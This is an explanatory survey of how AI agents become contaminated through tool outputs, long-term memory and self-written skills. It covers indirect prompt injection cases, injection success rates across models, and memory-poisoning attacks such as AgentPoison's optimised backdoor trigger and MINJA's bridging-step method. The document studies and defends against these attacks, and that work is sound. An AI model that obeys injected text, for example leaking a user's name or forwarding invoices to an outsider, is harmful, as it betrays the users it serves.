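# Memory, tool calls and learned skills as contamination channels in AI agents

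## How an agent reads, acts and stores what it learned

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as write text. The model itself only produces text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Software around the model carries out actions such as opening web pages, searching a mailbox, editing files or sending a payment. Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and many can load written procedures for work that comes up often.

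Any of this material can be wrong. A web page may carry instructions from a stranger, and a note may record a preference the user never had. Contamination is false, hostile or misapplied content that has entered an agent's context, memory or skills, whether or not an attacker put it there. It enters through tool calls, long-term memory or skills, which are called contamination channels. Bad input is a problem for every computer system, but an agent can also store a falsehood, copy it into other records, and read it back a month later as settled knowledge.

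### One task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer who works on Codex, describes in detail how OpenAI's coding agent operates. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the result. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

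The context is the text that the model can see at one moment, made up of instructions, conversation, tool outputs and anything retrieved. In Codex, the context normally grows with every step because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This saves money by letting the provider reuse earlier computation, but it also means a misleading sentence from the third step is still in the context at the thirtieth.

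Every model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working, a process called compaction. The summary can keep a claim but omit that it came from a stranger's web page.

A session is one run of an agent on one task, starting with a fresh context. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they retain nothing from one call to the next. Within a session, software makes the model appear to remember by resending the whole history with each call. When the session ends, any information that has not been saved is lost.

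In an agent with memory, the software has to look up stored material that seems relevant and place it next to the request before the first call to the model. After the last call, it has to select what to keep.

### Tools and their descriptions

A tool puts text into the context at two points. The tool description, which explains what the tool does and when to use it, is there before the agent calls any tool. The tool output, such as a web page, an email or a command's result, arrives after a call. In both cases, someone other than the user often wrote the text.

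Most developers once had to connect each tool to each application separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for making these connections (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the protocol, a server offers tools, and a client (the agent's software) asks the server for a list of them. The specification requires each entry to have a name, a description and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). A weather tool might take a city name and return a line of text with the temperature.

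The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on the context and the user's request. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse each call. The list of tools may change over time, so the model may later read descriptions that differ from the ones the user checked.

Servers can attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data. These hints are useful when they are accurate, but nothing in the protocol prevents a server from marking a tool as read-only and then deleting files with it, so clients must distrust the hints unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) added in March that a tool's danger depends on the other tools in the session. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone. If the session also includes a tool for sending data out, an attacker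 who controls one email may be able to extract private messages.

### What long-term memory holds

Long-term memory is a store outside the model that persists across sessions. It may be a plain text file, a database or a network of linked notes. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) borrowed a division from psychology that researchers still use in some form. Semantic memory holds facts about the world and the user, episodic memory holds records of past events, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, group events and procedures together as "experiential" memory, but the difference between events and procedures matters for contamination. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* described writing to procedural memory as "significantly riskier" than writing to semantic or episodic memory, because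 a bad procedure can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

How does anything get into the store? Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The developer's standing instructions contain a general policy, such as saving whatever seems important, and the model judges what qualifies.
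- Compaction produces a summary, and the software saves it to the store.
- The agent finishes a task, judges that its method was worth keeping, and turns the method into a procedure.

In all but the first, the model's judgment determines what the entry contains. An outsider may therefore be able to influence the store just by supplying content that looks worth saving, without issuing a command to save it.

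### Skills

A skill is a reusable set of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a kind of task. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats skills as units of procedural knowledge. An agent can accumulate them in an external library without changing the model.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder with one required text file and optional further documents and scripts. At startup the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill according to Agent Skills' *Specification*. If a skill seems to fit the task, the agent reads the main file, which has a recommended limit of 5,000 tokens. It opens the remaining files only when it needs them.

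This arrangement saves space, but it has two consequences for contamination. The short description sits in the context of every session, whether or not the agent uses the skill. The agent can also run a script from the folder without first reading it, so harmful code may execute without its text passing through the model.

Installed skills come from other people, and Anthropic advises users to install them only from trusted sources, or else to audit them. In October 2025 Anthropic said it hoped agents would eventually write their own skills from experience. By June 2026 Dash and colleagues were describing agents that write a skill after completing a task, recovering from an error or receiving a correction from the user. These skills have no outside author, but the experience behind them may include a hostile web page.

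### A notation for memory

We number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $x_t$ be the user's request in session $t$. The trajectory $\tau_t$ records, in order, the request, each action and the resulting observation, and the agent's final response to the user. A session may involve two actions or dozens.

Write $M_t$ for the contents of memory after session $t$, and $c_t$ for the context that the agent retrieves for request $x_t$. Two rules then describe the memory system:

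$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = R(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$U$ is the write rule and $R$ is the retrieval rule. The notation, except for the letter $R$, comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tracing poisoned memories.

Session $t$ reads the memory that session $t-1$ left behind, so new entries can first have an effect in session $t+1$. Substituting one rule into the other gives the path:

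$$c_{t+1} = R\big(U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t),\, x_{t+1}\big)$$

A web page that the agent reads in session $t$ is one of the observations in $\tau_t$. If $U$ keeps something from the page and $R$ selects that entry, the entry becomes part of the context of session $t+1$, where it can influence the agent's actions. These actions become part of $\tau_{t+1}$. $U$ computes $M_{t+1}$ from $\tau_{t+1}$, so the page can affect the agent's memory again.

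Hu and colleagues divide $U$ into two steps. Formation extracts potentially useful material from what happened, and evolution then merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries of little use. Contamination has to get through both steps. The notation has the agent read memory once, at the start of a task, and write once, at the end, but some real systems read and write throughout. In those systems, the agent can retrieve a false entry within the session that produced it.

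### One stream of text

These problems are worse because the model cannot reliably tell whose words it is reading. Developers wrap each piece of text in role tags, which mark it as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. The model should treat text with a tool tag as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are part of the text too. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the model's input as "a single continuous stream of tokens" that contains instructions, conversation, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. They find that models do not track the tags robustly and judge where text came from largely by how it sounds. A model can therefore give some of the user's authority to a sentence on a web page that sounds like the user.

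Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. Visitors to a website could once type a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would execute it. Programmers now send the command and the visitor's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training can make a model more likely to ignore commands in a web page, but he doubts that it will ever guarantee that the model ignores them.

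In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Memory worsens the problem because retrieved entries join the same stream, often right beside the user's request. A line from a stranger's email, saved as a note, may then look like something the user said.

### The invoice example

Suppose that in session 1 an agent going through a user's mailbox reads an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside address. This example is adapted from Yang and colleagues.

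If the user has also asked an agent without memory to send an invoice in session 1, the agent may believe the email and leak that one invoice. When the session ends, the context disappears. The email is still in the mailbox, so the agent could come across it again, but it would have to reread the email for each new leak.

If the agent has a memory, the write rule runs at the end of session 1 and stores what looks like a useful fact about the user, so $M_1$ contains a preference for forwarding invoices. In session 9 the user asks the agent to bill a client. As designed, the retrieval rule searches for entries about invoices and finds this one. The context of session 9 then contains what looks like an ordinary preference, without the hostile email it came from. Every later invoice is at risk in the same way. A request to book a flight probably wouldn't retrieve the entry, so the fault can go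 unnoticed for a long time.

The example can also follow the route from experience to procedure that Dash and colleagues describe. After sending several invoices, the agent writes a skill for the job. Each run that seemed to succeed included forwarding a copy, so the skill includes that as a numbered step. A stored preference is a claim about the user, which the model might still weigh against other evidence or ask about. The skill contains no such claim, only an instruction to forward a copy after attaching the file.

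### Entry, persistence and propagation

How the false preference got in, how long it will stay and whether it will spread are separate questions, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

The memory entry depends on what the agent read in session 1 and what the write rule kept. If someone caused the entry on purpose, it was memory poisoning, an attack that gets hostile content into long-term memory. The agent could also have stored the same entry by mistake, for instance by treating a request about a single invoice as a standing request.

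Persistence means that the original contaminated entry stays in the store and the agent reads it again. It depends on the write rule, which might overwrite or discard the entry each time the agent later applies it, and on how often the user's requests cause the agent to retrieve the entry.

Contamination propagates when it is copied or rewritten into entries that were not part of the original write. In session 9 the agent sends the invoice to two addresses, and the write rule records the event. Memory now holds a false preference and a true record of the agent acting on it, which looks like confirmation. The trajectory $\tau_t$ defined above excludes the retrieved context $c_t$, so in such a system the falsehood can reach a new entry only through something the agent did, observed or said. In a system that summarises its entire context, the falsehood can spread more directly, because the summary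 may repeat a retrieved entry that the agent ignored. A cascade is a chain in which contamination in one step, store or agent causes contamination in the next.

What a repair must remove depends on whether the false preference has only persisted in memory or has also propagated. If the agent has consulted the preference for a year without copying it, deleting that one entry stops invoices from going to the outside address. If the agent has already written the preference into a skill, the invoices will keep going there even after the user deletes the entry.

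## 2023 to 2024: hostile instructions in tool outputs

When chatbots first became widely used, security researchers worried mainly about attacks by users. A user could hijack an application built on a language model by typing instructions that overrode its original task, or could get it to reveal the developer's private instructions. People also traded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, often by setting up a fictional scene in which it has none. Developers therefore concentrated on filtering what users typed.

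In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attack on the user in which someone else writes the prompt. They named it indirect prompt injection. The attack was possible because applications such as Microsoft's Bing Chat had begun to fetch web pages and pass them to the model, so anyone who could write a page could add text to the model's input.

### An attacker without access

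The attacker in this threat model cannot log in to the victim's application or interact with the model directly. The attacker controls only a piece of text, and the attack begins when the application fetches it. The attacker can put the text on a public page, use search engine tricks to push the page up the results, and wait for an application to find it, or hide the text in a code package that programmers download. The attacker can also email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. The first injection can be very short, containing only an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

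Attacks on machine-learning models had typically involved optimisation algorithms and some expertise, but hostile instructions in tool outputs can be a few sentences of ordinary language. Greshake and colleagues compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running a stranger's code.

The researchers tested the idea on two main targets. The first was a mock assistant, built mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4, with tools for searching, opening web addresses, handling email, reading an address book and keeping notes, all of which returned prepared content. The second was Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser. To attack this real product without leaving an injection on the public web, they used a local page and hid the instructions in parts that a browser does not display.

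In one Bing Chat test, the hidden text told the model to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played a journalist asking about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked in turn about plans for the next day, work and pen names. It came up with this small talk itself, since the injection had specified only the goal. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website with the name scrambled into the address, so that a click would have sent the name to the attacker.

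Another injection told Bing Chat to give no answers from *The New York Times*. The chatbot went further and searched for evidence that the newspaper had lost its credibility. It then cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge, which has nothing to do with credibility. The injected instruction had led to new tool calls whose results seemed to support it.

Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it was in a web page. Injections against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs.

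By early 2023, these demonstrations had shown that the attack was possible and took little effort, but nobody could say how often it would work. Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates because they thought open-ended conversations were too hard to score. They did report that their injections often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show this.

### Early sketches of memory and spread

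Two of the demonstrations had effects beyond a single conversation. In one, the mock assistant's long-term memory was a simple store of labelled notes, and an injection made the assistant write part of the attack into it. The researchers then reset the assistant, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which compromised it again. The researchers deliberately chose a harmless effect (the assistant talked like a pirate), but a larger payload could have been delivered the same way.

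This is the simplest form of the path from $\tau_t$ to $c_{t+1}$, but both halves depended on an explicit request. The attacker's text told the assistant to save something, and the user asked it to look. An agent that saves and retrieves by itself needs neither request.

In the other demonstration, the assistant received a hostile email, opened the user's address book and forwarded the email to the contacts, whose own assistants might read it and do the same. The email acted as a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, but it was written as a paragraph of text. Greshake and colleagues also suggested that an application could write an injection into a memory that other applications share. They did not measure how many sessions a stored injection would survive, or how many recipients' assistants would forward the email.

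### From a fetched email to an action

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox is a fake marketing email that contains instructions for the assistant to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

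The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the inbox, including the fake email. This step works as intended, since the user wanted the assistant to read the mail. The tool's output enters the context after the user's request, so the attacker's sentences are closer to the point where the model will write its next words.

The model must generate its next step from a context that contains two sets of instructions. The email is tagged as tool output, but Ye and colleagues found that models follow such tags only loosely. The conflict is also harder to notice when the attacker's action resembles the user's task. A mail assistant routinely marks messages as read, for example, and Dziemian and colleagues picked harmful actions that were similarly close to the user's task. If the model outputs a tool call for the attacker's action, the software executes it like any other.

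The hostile text then stays in the context until the session ends or compaction replaces it. In most of Greshake and colleagues' tests, the injection kept influencing the model throughout the conversation. For example, if a user declined to give a name, the model might ask again. They also suspected that the model's contaminated answers, which remain in the context too, kept steering it. If so, deleting the fake email halfway through the session would leave part of its influence in place.

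The user sees a tidy summary of the inbox with one message missing. Most interfaces keep a log of the tool calls, but few people will read a long one.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) review 98 sources on attacks against agents and describe a similar sequence: hostile content is planted, the agent encounters it and acts on it, and persistence and eventual clean-up follow. They stress that planting and activation can happen far apart in time and in different components. In the email case, the assistant reads the message and acts on it in the same task.

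### Counting successes

The 2023 demonstrations did not show how often such attacks succeed, so researchers turned to benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases for comparing models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Two benchmarks from 2024 became standard references. *InjecAgent*, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, sorts injections by the kind of harm they are meant to cause. *AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, is an environment for testing both attacks and defences.

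Both tests put hostile text in the data an agent retrieves through its tools. According to a comparison by Dziemian and colleagues, neither covers coding agents or agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and neither checks whether the attack stays hidden from the user. Neither receives regular updates. Developers train new models against known attacks while attackers invent others, so a model may do well on a 2024 test and still be vulnerable to an attack from 2026.

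Dziemian and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by paying people to attack agents. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, together with several AI laboratories and government institutes from Britain and the United States. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for tool-calling agents, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't hint at it in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

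The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one company's training.

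These rates may overstate the danger in some ways and understate it in others. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the average also includes many attempts by beginners, and a few skilled participants achieved a disproportionate share of the successes. A patient expert would probably succeed more often than the average participant. In a separate Gray Swan test with attacks selected for strength, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That is nine times the success rate against Opus 4.5 in the competition.

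### Where the leading models stand

By the second half of 2026 the best rates had fallen a good deal. Anthropic published Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 5 and its competitors in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reproduce the figures. They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

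| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most robust model in the table.

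Anthropic's September releases continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model behind both as the company's most robust to date on the external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But a model that resists injections can still be easy to misuse. In agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

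An attack's chance of success depends on where it arrives as well as on the model. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported no successes in 200 attempts against the model in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 seldom fell for injections typed into the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

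Browser attacks on Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own software, failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is strong evidence that the success rate is low, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, a true rate of up to about 2.3% is still consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Some of the progress on Gray Swan's benchmark may also be specific to the style of attack, because after the competition the organisers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models so that it could improve the models.

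### Results that look like the system speaking

Tool outputs differ in how official they look. A restaurant's description of a dish obviously comes from the restaurant, while the confirmation that follows an order seems to come from the system. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately, calling the first kind the environment and the second tool feedback.

The benchmark has 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and online travel booking. They are spread evenly over five places where an attacker could interfere: the user's request, the agent's memory, its governing instructions, the environment and tool feedback. A language model judged whether each run broke a stated safety rule, and two people checked every verdict and corrected fewer than 5% of them. Across all tasks, the seven agents had attack success rates between 25% and 60%.

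Forged tool feedback was among the most effective attacks. It succeeded more than 80% of the time in each of the three domains against agents running on Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. In one case, an agent used a tool to create an order, and a forged reply worded as a system directive led it to place the order without asking the user. Such feedback could deceive even Claude Haiku 4.5, which was otherwise cautious.

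Zheng and colleagues then added the relevant safety rules to each agent's standing instructions. On the delivery tasks, the average success rate of attacks through the environment fell from 11.1% to 4.4%, but attacks through tool feedback still succeeded 45.3% of the time. Letting models reason at length before acting did not help much either. It usually made agents more vulnerable to attacks through tool feedback, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to justify following the forged message's instructions.

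The comparison has limits. An attacker can plant text in the environment by writing a product listing, but forging an order confirmation requires altering what the tool returns, which is much harder unless the attacker operates the tool. The tasks and wording also differed between the two attacks, and most of the seven models were not among the strongest of 2026. Still, the gap of 45.3% to 4.4% is large, and it fits the finding that models identify a text's origin by how it sounds. The gap also matters for agents that connect to strangers' tools, because a hostile operator can write the confirmations as well as the tool descriptions.

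### Can training and filters solve the problem?

The laboratories rely heavily on adversarial training. They write injections by hand or generate them with another model, include them in the model's training, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI did this for Atlas, its AI browser, in December 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal testing had found a new class of injections, and that the company responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. The case for adversarial training is that every attack the defenders find becomes training material. It should produce progress like the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, although the published rates do not separate the effect of training from that of other changes to the model.

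A filter inspects a page or email before the model sees it, or an action before the software executes it. Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that a simple filter will miss a disguised injection, such as one written in an encoding that the main model can decode. They also argued that a filter capable of decoding it is probably a language model that follows instructions, in which case an attacker can aim an injection at the filter.

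The main evidence against relying on either method comes from adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a particular defence and revises until one succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) as showing that the latest adaptive attacks easily get past defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%. The earlier results may still have been accurate, because they measured how a defence performed against a list of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and write an attack that is not on the list.

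Much of the defensive literature does not test safeguards even against a fixed list of attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack, but someone had tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of them. Strong protection was uncommon among the tested cases.

When OpenAI announced the Atlas update, it warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon. According to The Decoder, it has also admitted that the problem may never be fully solved. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already reached a similar view based on how language models are designed. The July post on Schneier on Security went further and called prevention "impossible in the general case", but added that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

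A reader of that post objected that the paper behind the word "impossible" is about jailbreaks by users and proves nothing about injections. The reader argued that today's models may always confuse some sources because they read one undivided stream of tokens, but that a different architecture might not. The objection is sound, since the case against a complete fix for current models rests on how they read text and on a record of broken defences, which is weaker than a proof. But the objection does not help anyone who has to run an agent on a current model.

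Evidence from 2026 suggests that training has made successful injections much rarer on the best models, but nobody has shown that it can rule them out. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how often an attacker can try. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. The risk also depends on what a successful attack can do. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI began comparing injection to social engineering, in which con artists manipulate employees. Companies train staff to spot fraud, but they also require a second signature on large payments because training sometimes fails. The equivalent for agents is to enforce limits outside the model, such as limits on what data from untrusted sources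 can influence.

### A small rate over many pages

Let $p$ be the probability that one injection succeeds. If attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The published figures allow a check on that assumption, because several tests report both a single attempt and a series:

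| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula predicts too much every time, and by the largest margin in the longest series. The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Suppose each scenario has its own success probability $q$, and the average of $q$ over all scenarios is $p$. The average chance of at least one success is then

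$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^n\big] \le 1 - (1-p)^n$$

with equality, for more than one attempt, only if $q$ is the same everywhere. An attacker who fails 50 times against a hard scenario will probably fail the 51st time too, while the easy scenarios have already fallen. The formula therefore exaggerates what repeated attempts on one target achieve.

An agent that reads the web is in a different position, because it meets many pages by different people in the course of different tasks. Independence is more plausible there, although still an assumption. Most pages are harmless, so let $h$ be the share that carry an injection. Over $N$ pages the probability of at least one success is

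$$P = 1 - (1-hp)^N$$

For 10,000 pages, of which one in a thousand is hostile, $P$ is about 2% at Opus 5's single-attempt rate and about 27% at GPT-5.6 Sol's. The share of hostile pages is illustrative, and the injections on ordinary hostile pages may be weaker than those in Gray Swan's tests.

A company that runs a thousand such agents on Opus 5 should expect about 20 of them to fall for at least one injection. That average is the same whether or not the agents fail independently. But if they all use the same model and read the same popular pages, one effective injection may fool hundreds of them at once, with long quiet periods in between.

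Long-term memory lets the risk build up. Suppose an agent on Opus 5 reads 10,000 pages a month, never clears its memory, and saves something from every successful injection. On the same assumptions, the chance that its memory holds at least one contaminated entry is 2% after the first month and about 21% after a year.

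## 2024 to 2025: the first attacks on long-term memory

The 21% estimate assumes that every successful injection leaves something in memory. Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant was the main evidence in 2023 that this could happen, but the user had to ask for the saved notes. Over the next two years, researchers planted false entries in the memories of experimental agents and commercial assistants. In early 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to do the same.

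The attacks differ mainly in how much access the attacker needs. The most demanding attack requires permission to write to the memory, while the least demanding only requires the user to open a document. Later academic papers described attacks that needed less access, but a security researcher had already used a shared document to plant memories in ChatGPT two months before the first paper appeared.

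### AgentPoison: write access and a trigger

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can add a few entries to the agent's memory. Its examples are memories hosted by an outside company and knowledge bases built from pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attack is a backdoor. The agent behaves normally until a request contains a particular short phrase, called the trigger, and then takes an action the attacker chose.

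The attack exploits the way many agents search their memories. Each entry pairs a past request with its solution. A model called an embedder converts every stored request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new request $x$ arrives, the software computes its embedding $e(x)$ and compares it with the embedding $e(k)$ of each stored request $k$:

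$$\text{sim}(x,k) = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(k)}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(k)\|}$$

The retrieval rule $R$ picks the few entries with the highest similarity, and the model uses them as examples to imitate.

A planted entry therefore has to be closer to the user's request than thousands of genuine entries. Chen and colleagues searched for a trigger $z$ that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. Let $x \oplus z$ be a request with the trigger added, $c_1, \dots, c_N$ the centres of the clusters that ordinary requests form, and $\bar e_z$ the average embedding of requests with the trigger. The search minimises

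$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_x\|e(x\oplus z)-c_n\| \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\|e(x\oplus z)-\bar e_z\|$$

The first term pushes requests with the trigger away from ordinary requests. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, pulls requests with the trigger towards one another. Two further constraints keep the trigger readable and make the model likely to produce the harmful action. The attacker then stores a few entries that contain the trigger. Almost no other entries lie close to requests with the trigger, so the size of the rest of the memory hardly affects whether the agent retrieves the attacker's entries.

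Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with two language models and two kinds of retriever. The last two columns average their results over those four combinations:

| Agent | Entries in memory | Planted | Share | Planted entries retrieved | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
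| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

Across all three agents, retrieval succeeded 81.2% of the time and the harmful outcome followed in 62.6% of tests. The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. The 80% figure matches the retrieval rate rather than the rate of harm, and more than 0.1% of the health-record memory was poisoned. With a single planted entry, the retrieval rate was 62%. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average, so routine use would not have revealed the backdoor.

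The 62.6% probably includes some mistakes that the attack didn't cause. In one question-answering setup with Llama 3, the harmful outcome occurred in 72.3% of tests, although the model produced the attacker's chosen action in only 22.5% of the cases where retrieval succeeded. The same agent answered fewer than half of the questions correctly without an attack.

The bigger limitation is that the attacker needs write access to the memory and must know the embedder, although triggers built for one embedder often worked on others. Someone must also get the trigger into the user's request, but a rewording with the same meaning usually worked too.

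### MINJA: an ordinary account

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argued that attackers often have neither kind of access. In the paper's attack, MINJA, the attacker is a regular user who types questions and reads the answers, and the agent itself writes the poisoned records to its memory.

Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker needs the agent's memory to contain a record in which a question about A is followed by reasoning that looks up B. The agent would not write such a record on its own, so the attacker supplies bridging steps, a short false explanation of why the agent should look up B's data. At first the attacker adds this explanation to an otherwise normal question. The agent accepts it, repeats it in its reasoning and stores the exchange.

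That record is still less likely to be retrieved for a genuine user, because the odd text in the stored question makes it less similar to anything such a user would ask. The attacker therefore repeats the question, removing more of the explanation each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records and imitates their reasoning, so the false link stays in the answer after it has gone from the question. The final record contains an ordinary question about A and reasoning about B. The attacker prompts each step, but the contamination spreads from record to record by the same process that helps an agent learn from experience.

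Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries. Later, when a victim asked about the targeted patient, medicine, product or term, the agents followed the false reasoning 76.8% of the time. This second rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of health records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated questions barely changed, except in the multiple-choice test, where it fell by 10 percentage points.

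MINJA depends on the attacker and victim sharing one memory. A hospital might well give its staff an agent with a common memory, so that one doctor's solved query helps the next. A personal assistant normally keeps each user's memory separate, so an attacker could only poison their own. Dong and colleagues reply that the attacker could hijack the victim's account, but someone who controls the account can often read the data directly and has less need to poison the memory.

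Genuine records in the memory can also make the attack less successful. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries in the memory from 25 to 100, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it barely changed in shopping tasks. They suggest that questions in the first set are short and alike, so a question about patient A closely resembles many harmless records about other patients.

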